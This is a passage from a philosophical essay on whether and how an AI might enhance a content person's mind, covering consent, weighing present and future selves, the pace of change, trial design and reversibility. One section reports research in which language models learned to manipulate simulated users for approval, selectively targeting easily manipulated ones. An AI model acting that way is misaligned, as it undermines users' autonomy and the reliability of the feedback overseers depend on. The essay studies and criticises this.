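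Ana also knows more about what she is choosing than someone choosing to become a vampire does. She reasons better than she did at ten, and she has sometimes woken up able to solve easily a problem she couldn't solve the night before. She has outgrown some enthusiasms and doesn't mourn them. A small enhancement might be like these changes, though a very large one might not be.

Paul suggests that we choose based on whether we want to discover who we will become. Ana can answer that question. She might be curious, or she might like who she is and not want to find out. She can also consent without meeting Paul's standard of rational choice, because consenting means giving permission, and people can permit things whose outcome they can't picture. Having a first child is one of Paul's real-life examples of a transformative choice, and hardly anyone thinks that couples are incapable of agreeing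 to it.

But Ana does have to know that there is something she can't picture. If an AI showed her a moving simulation of her enhanced life and let her believe she had now seen what it would be like, she would understand less than if it had told her it couldn't show her.

### How doctors handle it

Some patients already have to decide whether to consent to treatments that may change what they value. Paul describes a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. He can't know what hearing is like, or how much he will care about that community once he can hear. Surgeons explain what they can to such patients, and don't consider them incompetent to consent because they can't imagine sound.

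Psychedelic therapy is closer to Ana's case, because a change in outlook is one of its reported effects. In 2011 the psychologists Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths reported that people who had a mystical experience on psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, scored higher on openness more than a year later. Openness is a personality trait that covers imagination, interest in art and tolerance of other views. Most people would welcome more of it, but a patient who came for help with depression might not have expected their personality to change.

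In *Ethics and Ego Dissolution* (2021), the bioethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti argue that the usual consent process for psychiatric drugs is inadequate for psilocybin. Patients often say the experience was impossible to describe, and some come away with new beliefs about God or the nature of reality. Smith and Sisti therefore propose "enhanced consent", in which the clinician uses prompts to discuss these possible changes explicitly with the patient.

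This approach treats the transformation as one more thing to disclose. It can't give the patient the missing experience, but it stops her from mistaking a change of outlook for a mere side effect. Ana's AI could do the same in more detail by going through the things she cares about, telling her how likely each is to change, and asking how she feels about that. She might find that she can accept losing her interest in detective novels but not her patience with her mother.

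Ana's case is harder for two reasons. She is content, so she lacks the strong reason a severely depressed patient has to accept a strange treatment. Clinicians can also tell that patient what happened to earlier patients, but the first people to take Ana's course would have no predecessors.

### Weighing the present self against the future one

Pettigrew's book is about Paul's second difficulty, which is whose judgement should decide. He writes that he spent over a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change what he valued. He proposes thinking of a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, who decides on behalf of all of them.

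In practice this means taking a weighted average for each option. We ask how highly each self would rate the resulting life, and multiply each rating by the weight that self deserves. Pettigrew's running example is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a conservation officer, which suits her present values, and joining the police, which doesn't. He cites evidence that police training makes recruits value conformity more, so Aneri can expect her values to shift to suit the job.

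Suppose Ana now rates life after accepting at 4 and life after refusing at 10. If she accepted, her enhanced self would rate the resulting life at 20. If she refuses, her values stay as they are, so refusing gets 10 from her present and future selves alike. We can leave out her past selves for simplicity. If her present self has weight *w* and her future self has the rest, the scores are:

Accept: 4*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 − 16*w*

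Refuse: 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10

Accepting and refusing score equally when *w* is 0.625. If Ana gives her two selves equal weight, accepting scores 12 and she should accept. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.7, accepting scores 8.8 and she should refuse.

Pettigrew doesn't think there is one correct weight. He follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in thinking we have more reason to care about selves who are closely connected to us, for example by shared memories and values. This leaves Ana some freedom, so the AI can't settle the matter by calculation. If it picked *w*, it would be making the decision for her.

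### Comparing the two scales

The calculation also assumes that Ana's 20 and her 10 are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares this to averaging temperatures from two cities, which makes no sense if one is in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. Two selves may also use different units. If the enhanced Ana's "20" is worth only 12 on her present scale, Ana should accept only if *w* is below 0.25. If it is worth 10, she should refuse whenever her present self has any weight.

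One natural repair is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and everyone's best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible ways for life to go. Each one becomes his new 0 and raises everything else on the scale, so lemon ice cream counts as better for him whenever he thinks of a worse form of torture. Enhancement would make this problem acute, since a much cleverer Ana could presumably imagine both better and worse lives than she can now.

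Another possible fix is to find two things that Ana values exactly as much after enhancement as before, and use them to align the two scales. Even chocolate ice cream doesn't work, because her overall rating of a future in which she eats it changes too. That rating depends on everything else in that future, including whether she is enhanced.

Pettigrew's own method compares differences in value. Looking back, the enhanced Ana might judge that she values her new life more than she used to, and that the increase equals the difference she used to see between two particular lives, say one with the choir and one without. Two such comparisons are enough to put her old and new values on a common scale. People seem able to make these judgements, at least roughly. But Ana needs the answer before she decides, when there is no enhanced Ana to ask. The AI would have to predict the comparisons, and a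 modest error could reverse the verdict.

### Designing someone easy to please

A worse problem is that the AI would partly determine a number it then uses in the sum. Suppose it could adjust the course so that the enhanced Ana was delighted by nearly everything and rated her life at 100. Accepting would then score higher unless her present self had a weight above about 0.94.

Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection, after the advice to fit one's desires to the world when one can't change the world. In his example of how bad the results can be, an activist rates life under an oppressive government at 2, and life in the slightly freer country she could help to bring about at 6. She could instead learn to love the oppression, and would then rate it at 15. If her past, present and future selves count equally, learning to love it scores (2 + 2 + 15) / 3, or about 6.3. That is higher than the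 6 for the freer country, so equal weighting implies that she should give up her activism.

Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests that we might give no weight to selves with monstrous values, and that other selves should count for less the further their values are from our present ones. On this view, a designer who made Ana absurdly easy to please would also reduce the weight given to her new self.

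This helps, but how much depends on how steeply the weight falls, and Pettigrew gives no exact rule. If a future self rates her life at 100, the weight would have to fall below about 6% before refusing scored higher. This weighting also counts against every large change of values, including those most people would call growing up. It seems better to keep the AI from using the sum as a target. An AI can offer Ana a way to think better and honestly report that it would probably make her more contented, but it shouldn't add contentment to the design just to make accepting look more rational.

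### "She will be glad afterwards"

People often defend a drastic choice by saying that they, or the person they are choosing for, will be glad of it later. Ana's AI could say this sincerely, since it expects her to approve. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has examined where such reasoning goes wrong. In a similar case that Pettigrew discusses, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Deborah should wait, even though she knows that if she conceives now she will love that particular child, be glad she did it, and not wish she had had a different one instead.

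If Ana accepts, she will be glad she did. If she refuses, her values will stay the same, so she will still rate refusal at 10 and acceptance at 4, and will be glad she refused. Since she would approve of either choice afterward, she can't use that approval to decide between them.

Choosing the option you will be glad you chose can even lead you to the worse one. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by lemon sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate sorbet, and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, followed by chocolate ice cream. If you order the second, you will be glad you got the ice cream instead of the sorbet, and if you order the first, you will wish you had got the ice cream. But you should order the first, because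 you will enjoy your dessert. Asking whether you will be glad means comparing the two desserts using the tastes you end up with, but what matters is how much you would enjoy each dessert with the tastes its own pill gives you.

Regret is also harder to interpret than it looks. Pettigrew imagines Cheragh, a writer who knows that working on her novel will raise her literary standards so much that she will wish she hadn't written it. Her regret would be a sign that she had learned something. If the enhanced Ana regretted the course, the AI should take that seriously, particularly if it had expected her to approve, but her regret wouldn't prove that the course had made her life worse.

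Later approval still matters. If the AI expected Ana to end up miserable and resentful, it shouldn't offer the course at all. But her approval afterward can't replace permission beforehand. The surgeon who secretly improved her patient's memory would have wronged him even if he came to enjoy having it.

### When the AI can influence the reward

Researchers in AI alignment have formulated the same problem mathematically. The main earlier work is *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024). It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI's actions move the world from one state to another and a reward function scores the results. The reward function usually represents what a person wants and stays fixed. The paper makes it part of the state, so the AI's actions can change what the person wants as well as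 what she gets.

Once the reward can change, a designer has to decide which version counts, and familiar methods already make that choice implicitly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) shows that learning by watching people favours the values they had at the start. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common, favours the values they have after the interaction. An AI trained on how satisfied Ana was at the end could score well either by giving her what she wanted or by changing what she wanted.

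Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious alternative, under which the AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every self the person might become. This protects Ana, because her present self rates accepting at 4 and refusing at 10. However, the rule always permits doing nothing and often permits little else. For example, a teacher could not get bored teenagers to love poetry if, at the start of the school year, they would have preferred a free period. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and found that each one either permitted influence that people wouldn't want or was too cautious.

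Later experiments suggest that this danger can arise in practice. In a follow-up paper from late 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, models could learn to identify those users and behave normally with everyone else. The users were simulated and the models are now old, but a more capable model trained in that way would have the same incentive.

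### Aspiration and adventure

So far the question has been which of Ana's selves should win. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), looks instead at how a person gets from one self to the other. She thinks people usually work their way into important values gradually, rather than acquiring them in a single leap as the vampire does. A student who signs up for a course on classical music may find symphonies dull but suspect they contain something she can't yet hear. She listens because she wants to become someone who can hear it.

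Callard says that such a student acts on *proleptic* reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a value that she expects to understand better later. This partly answers Paul. The student doesn't have to judge her future self's values with no idea what they are like, because she already has a faint sense of them, which gets clearer as she learns. At each point she can see a little better whether she wants to continue. Her new love of music is also her own achievement in a way it wouldn't be if it had come from a pill.

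Ana might aspire to something the course would give her. She has occasionally followed a hard argument to the end, enjoyed it, and wished she could do it more often. But she has no inkling of anything good about being indifferent to the choir, so that part of the change would just happen to her.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, applies Callard's idea to enhancement far beyond present human limits. People already go through transformations when they become parents, soldiers and doctors, so he doesn't think the transformation itself is the main difficulty. Our present values usually include some openness to having different ones, and he thinks it plausible that we can only choose by our present values. Radical enhancement is special because nobody has done it. Someone thinking about medical school can watch doctors and talk to them, but the first person to be radically enhanced would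 have no role models, mentors or self-help books. Blackford says her choice would be less like an aspiration than an adventure, such as a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", but with much higher risks. He takes this as a reason to start with moderate enhancement.

Ana could judge enhanced role models by the values she has now. She could see for herself whether they still visited their parents, kept their promises and laughed at things she finds funny. This would avoid Paul's objection about vampires, because she wouldn't have to rely on enhanced people's own judgments of their lives, which they would make by enhanced standards. An AI that had already enhanced some people could, with their permission, help her meet them, including those who regretted it.

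### Three ways to come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, gives a more general account of when a change of values is acceptable. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of online posts, she argues that AI systems should neither cause *illegitimate* value change nor prevent *legitimate* value change. She calls a change legitimate if the process that led to it was acceptable, whatever the resulting values. She illustrates this with people who all end up loving jazz.

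Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert that his friend adores. He suspects he is missing something, so he listens carefully for several weeks and comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Most people would say that something went wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's, and the fault can't lie in the love of jazz, since they share it. According to Ammann, the difference is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, while the cult largely took that power away from Elsa.

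Finley's case is harder to classify. A recommendation system shows Finley video after video about jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have stopped watching. But Finley never set out to like jazz, and the company that built the system wanted people to keep watching. Ammann thinks this case shares features with both of the others.

Ana's course would fall between Daniel's concerts and Elsa's drugs. She would choose it knowingly, but much of the change would come from an intervention on her brain and not from anything she listened to or thought about. The test therefore depends heavily on whether she can correct course. By the end, Elsa might be free to leave the cult but no longer want to. Likewise, if the first month of Ana's course removed her desire to turn back, the freedom to stop would do her little good. She would have to be able to stop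 while she still cared about the things that might make her want to, which is one reason the pace matters.

One objection from readers of Ammann's posts was that some changes are acceptable even if nobody can stop halfway. Crossing a hanging bridge may be an example, if stopping in the middle is dangerous. They asked why being unable to turn back should matter if a person's present self and her wiser future self would both endorse the change. Ammann saw the appeal of this, but doubted that there is a single wiser self to consult or that we could find out what that self would accept. She admitted that her test would forbid even pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless everyone affected could back out.

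Ammann seems right about the button, since other people's minds are at stake, but the case is different for someone crossing the bridge alone. If Ana understood that one stage of the course couldn't be interrupted and chose it anyway, she would have directed her own life even though she couldn't change direction for a while. Self-determination seems more basic than the power to correct course, which is mostly a way of protecting it.

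The other objection was that our deepest values shouldn't change at all, and that what looks like legitimate value change is only a change in how we pursue them. On this view, Daniel always valued beauty and has found a new source of it. This may be true of Daniel. But the objector conceded that real people don't have fixed and consistent deepest values, and often can't tell which of their values are deepest. An AI that tried to protect Ana's deepest values would first have to decide what they were, and might protect the wrong ones.

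That would be the other danger Ammann describes, preventing legitimate change. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that once we express a value as a simple measure, we stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Students who chase high grades may forget to be curious. Similarly, an assistant that recommended hobbies to Ana by matching them to a fixed list of her interests could fail to show her anything new she might grow to love. So keeping her values the same isn't enough to respect her autonomy.

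### Rules for influencing what people want

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers what a personal AI adviser should do when its user's values change. It could "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she values now. Suppose she told it last year that she wanted to give up meat, and today she wants to eat a meat dish that a generous host has cooked for her. She may have changed her mind, in which case an adviser that drops anchor will nag her, or she may be giving in to temptation, in which case one that chases the horizon will let her down.

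Lang says the adviser should reason about it with her. It should point out the gap between what she said and what she is doing, ask what has changed, and expect a better explanation for a bigger reversal. This approach suits Ana well. If she said after the first stage of the course that she no longer cared about singing, the AI could show her what she had written in January about why it mattered. She might find it touching and a little foreign, or she might be alarmed. But the course would already have altered her judgement, so this conversation can't replace what she decided beforehand.

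Kanwal and Tran try to turn such concerns into five limits that engineers could build into a system. An AI shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against her long-term values, leave her wishing things had gone differently, shift her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on shifting preferences is the most precise. The designers compare the preferences the person would be expected to have with and without the AI's influence, and cap both the difference at each moment and the total over time. The right baseline for this comparison varies. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the student with one who had a human teacher, since a student who learned nothing would be a strange standard. They don't specify how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences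 or how high to set the caps.

Two of these limits have problems that have already come up. Kanwal and Tran use the preferences a person has at the end to measure whether she wishes things had gone differently, so an AI could pass that test by making her easy to please, and they need the other limits to rule this out. The cap on influence measures how far someone's values move, whether or not she wanted them to. If an AI had been Daniel's guide to jazz, it might have exceeded the cap by helping him make a change he had chosen. Finley's recommendation system stayed under the cap because it nudged only a few preferences, even though Finley had never thought about them.

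One way to fix this would be to let the person set the limits. Before the course began, Ana could tell the AI which changes she welcomed, which she would tolerate and which she ruled out. She might allow any change to her taste in novels, accept some risk to her attachment to the choir, and refuse any stage likely to make her care less about her daughter. The AI would then have to leave out that stage, even if it predicted that the enhanced Ana wouldn't miss what she had lost. This would give her some say in who she became, though she still couldn't picture that person beforehand.

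## How fast a mind may be changed

Ana's limits cover which of her values the AI may change, but the same total change could take a weekend or ten years. Ammann's test is already a reason not to do it in a weekend, since Ana has to be able to stop while she still cares about what she might lose. There are other reasons to go slowly, and some apply even if she never wants to stop.

### Absorbing each gain

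In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky proposes that people should get smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb the new intelligence. He had argued for a lower limit on this pace in *Complex Novelty* (2008), where he worries that someone who kept having adventures without getting smarter would drown in disconnected memories. That might be a problem for someone aged 900, but Ana is 45, so only the upper limit matters to her.

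The same essay explains why becoming smarter can make life duller for a while. Solving a first Rubik's Cube teaches a person something deep, such as that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. The second cube is less exciting because she can't have the same insight twice. A smarter person uses up such lessons faster, though she can also take on problems that used to be too hard for her. If Ana starts spotting the murderer by page thirty of a mystery, she will need something harder to read, and over a year she could probably find it. But if the whole change happened overnight, she would be bored by her books, her job and some of her friends before she had anything to replace them.

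In *Changing Emotions* (2009), Yudkowsky considers what else a sudden change would disrupt. He imagines a man whose brain becomes a woman's overnight. If the man was a judo expert, the woman would need another year of practice to become one, unless an AI adjusted her skills. His memories might seem alien to her, since the brain circuits that recorded them would no longer exist as they were. Yudkowsky doubts that he would call the person who woke up "me". One reader replied that there is no fact of the matter, so anyone who wants to try the change can decide that they are still themselves. Ana doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if she is certain to be the same person afterwards, she will have a lot to adjust to, and that will be easier if the change comes in stages.

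Yudkowsky gives no figures or evidence for his limits, and he wrote the laws as advice for people imagining utopias. But the upper limit suggests it would be sensible to check whether Ana has got used to the last gain before she receives another. He also prefers small changes to a mind over large ones, because we can't imagine the results of large ones. Ana can't picture the person she would be at the end of the course, but she can probably picture being as sharp every day as she now is on her best mornings.

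### Judging well in unfamiliar conditions

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, argued that even an aligned AI could corrupt people's values by accident. A machine-learning program that recognises images may work well on photographs like those it learned from, but fail on unfamiliar ones or on ones that somebody has altered slightly to fool it. Dai saw no reason to think that human values are more reliable. If an AI gave people great power very quickly, or put them in very strange situations, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might then lead them to essentially random judgments.

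Suppose Ana forgives people easily, partly because she forgets what they did. After a large improvement in her memory, she can recall every slight from her oldest friend, word for word, back to 1998. The enhancement didn't alter her views on forgiveness, but they worked because she had an ordinary memory, and now they may lead her to end the friendship. She could learn to forgive things she remembers perfectly, but that would take practice, and she might lose the friend first.

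One commenter thought Dai's comparison was weak. People's quick intuitions may go badly wrong in new conditions, the commenter argued, but people can also reason explicitly, and they can often tell when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has worked well in a world very unlike the one in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might reach the right answers, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But he expected it to go wrong often before then, and thought it might succeed only for the minority who are especially good at it. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but sometimes both are wrong in the same direction, as he thought they were in people who joined cults.

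Another commenter asked how somebody's values could be mistaken at all, when they are the standard by which we judge mistakes. He expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. Dai had no full answer. He pointed out that some values seem more arbitrary than others, and that we would hardly want an AI to promote a value somebody held only because a cosmic ray had hit their brain. A third commenter argued that if we can never recognise the situations in which our values misfire, the problem is hopeless, and if we can, there is no problem.

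The dilemma leaves out how much time Ana has to adjust. She may be able to recognise that her anger at her friend is a side effect of her new memory, but only after living with it for some months and having a few conversations with people who know them both. The first commenter's reply, the best of the three, therefore gives the AI another reason to go slowly, because if explicit reasoning protects people in unfamiliar conditions, they need enough time to use it.

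### Hidden side effects

We have assumed that Ana's course is medically safe, but a change can leave her healthy and still have effects that nobody intended. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that each part of the brain works properly only if the other parts work as they usually do. His example was Williams syndrome, in which people lack a small piece of one chromosome. They struggle with arithmetic and shapes, but they talk fluently and are extremely friendly, and as children they often lack the usual fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggests that the front of their brain is about the normal size while the back is smaller, so signals from the front dominate. If that is right, an AI that enlarged the front of a healthy brain might cause some of the same effects. Yudkowsky also warned that a fourth or fifth change might break something that still worked after the first three.

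Some readers thought he was too gloomy. One cited research showing that biological systems are generally robust, but admitted that a system that resists damage will also resist improvement. Another pointed out that people often recover abilities after a brain injury, and guessed that the brain could adapt to moderate enhancements if they came a few years apart.

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turns this kind of worry into a question about any proposed enhancement. If it would really be an improvement, why haven't we already evolved it? Bostrom and Sandberg think there are three kinds of good answer. Conditions may have changed since our brains evolved, so that a trait's benefits now outweigh its drawbacks. Evolution may have been unable to produce the enhancement, as it was unable to produce a silicon chip. Or the trait may be good for us without having helped our ancestors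 to survive and have children. If none of these answers fits, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

A common objection to arguments from evolution is that our brains evolved for hunter-gatherers who were short of food, while we have plenty of food and different goals. Bostrom and Sandberg's question takes account of this objection, which is right about only some enhancements. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. A treatment that gave people more mental energy and made them burn more calories would have been dangerous on the savannah, but it would suit most people who have plenty of food. There is more reason to be suspicious of drugs that let people sleep less, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does.

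An enhancement can pass this test and still take away something Ana values. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that a greater ability to work with abstract symbols might be worth having even if it left less of the brain for smell or for navigating by landmarks. This would be a good trade for most office workers, but someone who loves cooking might hate it, and she might not notice for weeks that her food had lost its flavour. The AI should therefore leave enough time after each change for unexpected losses to show up, and avoid making several changes at once when it can, so that it is clear which change caused a loss.

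The AI can't always avoid making large changes. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the appendix, which we might be better off without. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution, which works by small steps, may have no way to get rid of it, but a surgeon can remove it in one operation. Some improvements to the brain may also have halfway stages that are worse than either end. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Changing Emotions*, where he notes that the brain did not evolve to be stable halfway between two forms. So the safest step is the smallest one that leaves Ana in a stable condition, and it may not be very small.

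### Small steps that add up

Suppose the course has 20 steps, and each one weakens Ana's commitment to the choir by 5% of what was left. No single step looks alarming, but after all 20 she would have about 36% of her original commitment (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). If she goes to 50 rehearsals a year now, and her attendance is a fair measure of her commitment, she would end up going to about 18. The result is the same whether the steps come a week apart or a year apart.

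In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander describes how someone could agree to every step of a change they would refuse as a whole. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But he might accept the money to take a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. He decides that he can safely take five of these pills. But the decision about the sixth falls to a Gandhi with 95% of the original reluctance, who cares slightly less about pacifism and thinks 90% would be fine. The 90% Gandhi is comfortable with 85%, and so on, until he becomes a murderer.

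Alexander proposes that the original Gandhi set a limit in advance and make it hard to cross. He could swear an oath to stop at five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Five is somewhat arbitrary, but that doesn't matter as long as he treats it as the limit. One could also treat the whole slope as a single decision, as people do when they tell an alcoholic that he can't have just one drink.

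For Ana, this means asking at the start whether she would accept keeping only 36% of her commitment to the choir in return for the full gain in reasoning. If she would, the result is a large change she has chosen rather than a slippery slope. If she wants to keep at least 80%, she can take four steps of 5%, which leave her with 81%, but not a fifth, which would leave her with 77%. She could still take all 20 steps if the AI can find a version in which each reduces her commitment by only about 1.1%. Kanwal and Tran's cap on the total change in a person's preferences has the same purpose, but Ana would set this limit herself.

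Judging the whole path at the start has a serious drawback, because Ana then makes every decision when she knows least about the path. Callard's music student would have been foolish to decide, before her first lecture, the most she would ever let herself enjoy a symphony. Ana may learn things on the way that rightly change her mind. So she should also review the course at fixed points, each time comparing herself with how she was at the start rather than a month earlier.

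The reviews don't solve Gandhi's problem by themselves, because Ana has already changed by the time she carries them out. She can reduce the problem by setting firm limits at the start on changes to the few things she cares about most, and by having other people supply some of the evidence. She also has to allow for ordinary drift, since people's goals change all the time without enhancement, and they seldom mind. Ana might be tired of the choir by 47 even without the course, so the AI could compare her with other long-standing members who haven't taken it.

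### When waiting is expensive

Ana would lose little by going slowly, but people with few years left to live would lose much more. Suppose the benefit of a two-year course grows evenly from nothing to its full level. Compared with getting the full benefit immediately, a person who lives through both years loses the equivalent of one year of full benefit. If Ana has 40 years left, that is 2.5% of the total. A man with three years left loses a third. A woman with one year left would die halfway through the course, having had only a quarter of the benefit that an immediate change would have given her.

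Delay can also take away someone's chance to decide. A man of 70 with early Alzheimer's disease may be competent today but not in 18 months, so he could lose the ability to consent partway through a schedule that requires his consent every few months. The intervention would count as treatment rather than enhancement for him, but the problem of pace is the same. He also can't keep his present values by declining, because the disease will probably change them.

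For people like these, the AI should offer a faster course. Several of the arguments for slowness are weaker in their case. A side effect that takes ten years to appear doesn't matter to someone with one year to live, and she may accept losing interest in novels she used to love if she can finish writing her own. Doctors reason similarly when they let dying patients try drugs that they would not yet give to anyone else. The faster course gives up much of the protection that pauses provide, and the AI should admit this. It should also be careful about calling a case urgent, because Ana will die some day as well, and an AI that wanted her to hurry could always find a deadline to cite.

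### Who sets the pace

The AI knows more than Ana about what a larger step would do to her brain, but she knows better how much upheaval she is willing to accept, and she has the right to decide. It seems reasonable for the AI to set a maximum speed and let Ana choose any speed below it.

The maximum step size would be hard paternalism without a justification. The AI has a good one if it can't predict what a bigger step would do, because it then can't tell Ana what she would be agreeing to, and nobody has to supply a treatment they can't vouch for. A short pause after each step is only soft paternalism, since it lets Ana find out what that step did before she agrees to the next.

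Suppose, however, that the AI understands the fast version perfectly well. Before any change, Ana tells it that she would hate to spend two years half changed and wants to get it over with. She understands that she would be giving up the chance to stop while she still cared about the choir. The AI shouldn't overrule her by making her take the slow course.

Once the course has begun, Ana's requests to speed up should carry less weight, because the early stages may have produced them. She could agree beforehand to hold any such request until the next review. A request to slow down or stop should take effect at once. This difference favors going slowly, because a needless delay would set her back a few months, while going too fast may take away her wish to complain.

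Another reason not to let Ana's AI set the pace is that it might know how to make the next change long before it could tell whether the change was wise. This could happen if the philosophical and strategic competence of the most advanced AIs lags behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Forethought, a research organisation, has interviewed Dai about whether such a lag is inevitable.

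### What drug trials do

Medicine already has a routine for increasing a dose when nobody knows how much is safe. In the traditional design for early cancer trials, researchers give three patients a low dose and watch them for a set period, often about a month. If none of them has a serious side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose. If two do, the researchers stop increasing the dose. They write these rules down before the trial begins, so that nobody excited about the drug can argue for one more increase.

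Researchers also learned not to treat everyone at once. In 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy volunteers received an experimental antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. All six ended up in intensive care. If the researchers had waited a day after the first, the other five would have been fine. First trials of risky drugs now usually start with a single person. The people who offer Ana's course should also start with one volunteer, and wait much longer than a day before enrolling the next.

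The comparison has limits. Each patient in the cancer trial usually stays on one dose, while Ana would go through every stage herself, so the effects could build up in her. A month is also too short to see whether someone is drifting away from her friends. And a change of character is harder to detect than liver failure, which shows up in blood tests, because the change may feel to the person like an improvement. One of Yudkowsky's readers had taken an antidepressant that gave him more energy and a better mood, but also got him into pointless arguments. He thought he would have missed the connection if he had been less introspective, though his friends presumably noticed the arguments.

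### A schedule for Ana

Here is one way to put all this together. The numbers are guesses, and results from the first volunteers should replace them.

Ana says yes in October, but the enhancement doesn't begin for three months. During that time, a clinic that the AI doesn't run tests her reasoning and memory, and she records how she spends her time and what matters to her. She also sets her limits: she must still care about the choir at least 80% as much as she does now, and about her daughter no less than she does now. She asks a friend, Marta, to watch for changes she might miss.

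The course has eight stages. The first improves her reasoning by about as much as a good night's sleep does after a bad one, a difference she knows well. No later stage is bigger unless a smaller step would leave her unstable, and then the AI has to tell her so before she starts. The stages come three months apart, so the whole course takes two years. Before each stage, the AI writes down what it expects to happen and gives a copy to the clinic.

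At the end of each pause, the clinic repeats its tests and compares Ana's results with those from autumn. Marta says what she has noticed, without the AI in the room. Ana rereads what she wrote about the choir and asks herself whether she still understands the woman who wrote it, and whether she has got used to the latest stage. The course ends unless she then asks for the next stage. After the fourth stage, she reviews the rest of the course, including where the AI now expects it to lead.

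Ana can stop at any time for any reason. The course also stops if she crosses one of her limits, or if the AI's forecast is clearly wrong. Even a pleasant surprise would stop it, because a wrong forecast would show that the AI doesn't understand what it is doing to her.

Suppose the AI forecasts that each stage will weaken her commitment to the choir by 2%, but the true figure is 5%:

| Stages completed | Commitment left, as forecast | Commitment left, in fact |
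|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 2 | 96% | 90% |
| 4 | 92% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 77% |
| 8 | 85% | 66% |

After one stage, the gap is three points, too small for any test of how much someone loves singing to detect. If the clinic compared Ana only with how she was at the previous stage, it might never notice the change. By the fourth stage the gap is eleven points, and Marta could probably tell because Ana would be missing rehearsals. The course would stop there, just before Ana crossed her own limit.

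By then she may not mind, and she might say that 77% is plenty and ask to carry on, as the 95% Gandhi would. She should therefore decide at the start which limits she may move later and how. She might allow herself to lower the limit for the choir after another three months' wait and a long talk with Marta, but rule out lowering the limit for her daughter for at least five years. It is uncomfortable to hold a competent woman to a promise she made to herself when she was less clever, but she made it for exactly this situation, and keeping it only means that the AI leaves her mind as it is for now.

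## Reversibility, and who may ask for the change to be undone

If Ana's course stops after the fourth stage, she keeps about 81% of her old commitment to the choir, but stopping doesn't bring back the other 19%. Restoring that would require the AI to undo some of what it did. If she asks it to, she might mean removing the device or drug, restoring her old abilities, or restoring her old outlook, meaning what she cared about and how she saw her life. The experience of people with implants suggests that removing the device isn't enough to restore the rest.

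### What removing a device leaves behind

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends electric current into the brain through implanted electrodes, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. Doctors often call it reversible because they can switch it off, unlike older operations that destroyed a small piece of the brain. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, thinks this is partly right, since many effects disappear when the current stops. But inserting the electrodes can scar the brain, and two patients who had DBS for chronic pain developed epilepsy. In some people who had more than four and a half years of stimulation for movement disorders, the benefits persisted after it ended, possibly because their brains had reorganised. An earlier study of people who had only six months of stimulation did not find this. So a change that Ana could easily reverse in the first few months might be permanent a few years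 later.

Pugh also points out that a change can be temporary and still be out of a person's control. A cold goes away, but nobody can choose when. If Ana's love of singing would come back by itself at some point in the next ten years, she would be glad to know it, but it wouldn't give her a way to undo the change.

Removing a neural implant can leave people worse off than before they had it. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on removing these implants. Afterwards, a few Parkinson's patients went into a severe crisis in which their bodies stopped regulating functions such as heart rate, and some nearly died. An enhanced brain might also come to rely on its device, so Ana would need to know whether removal would return her to her old abilities or leave her below them.

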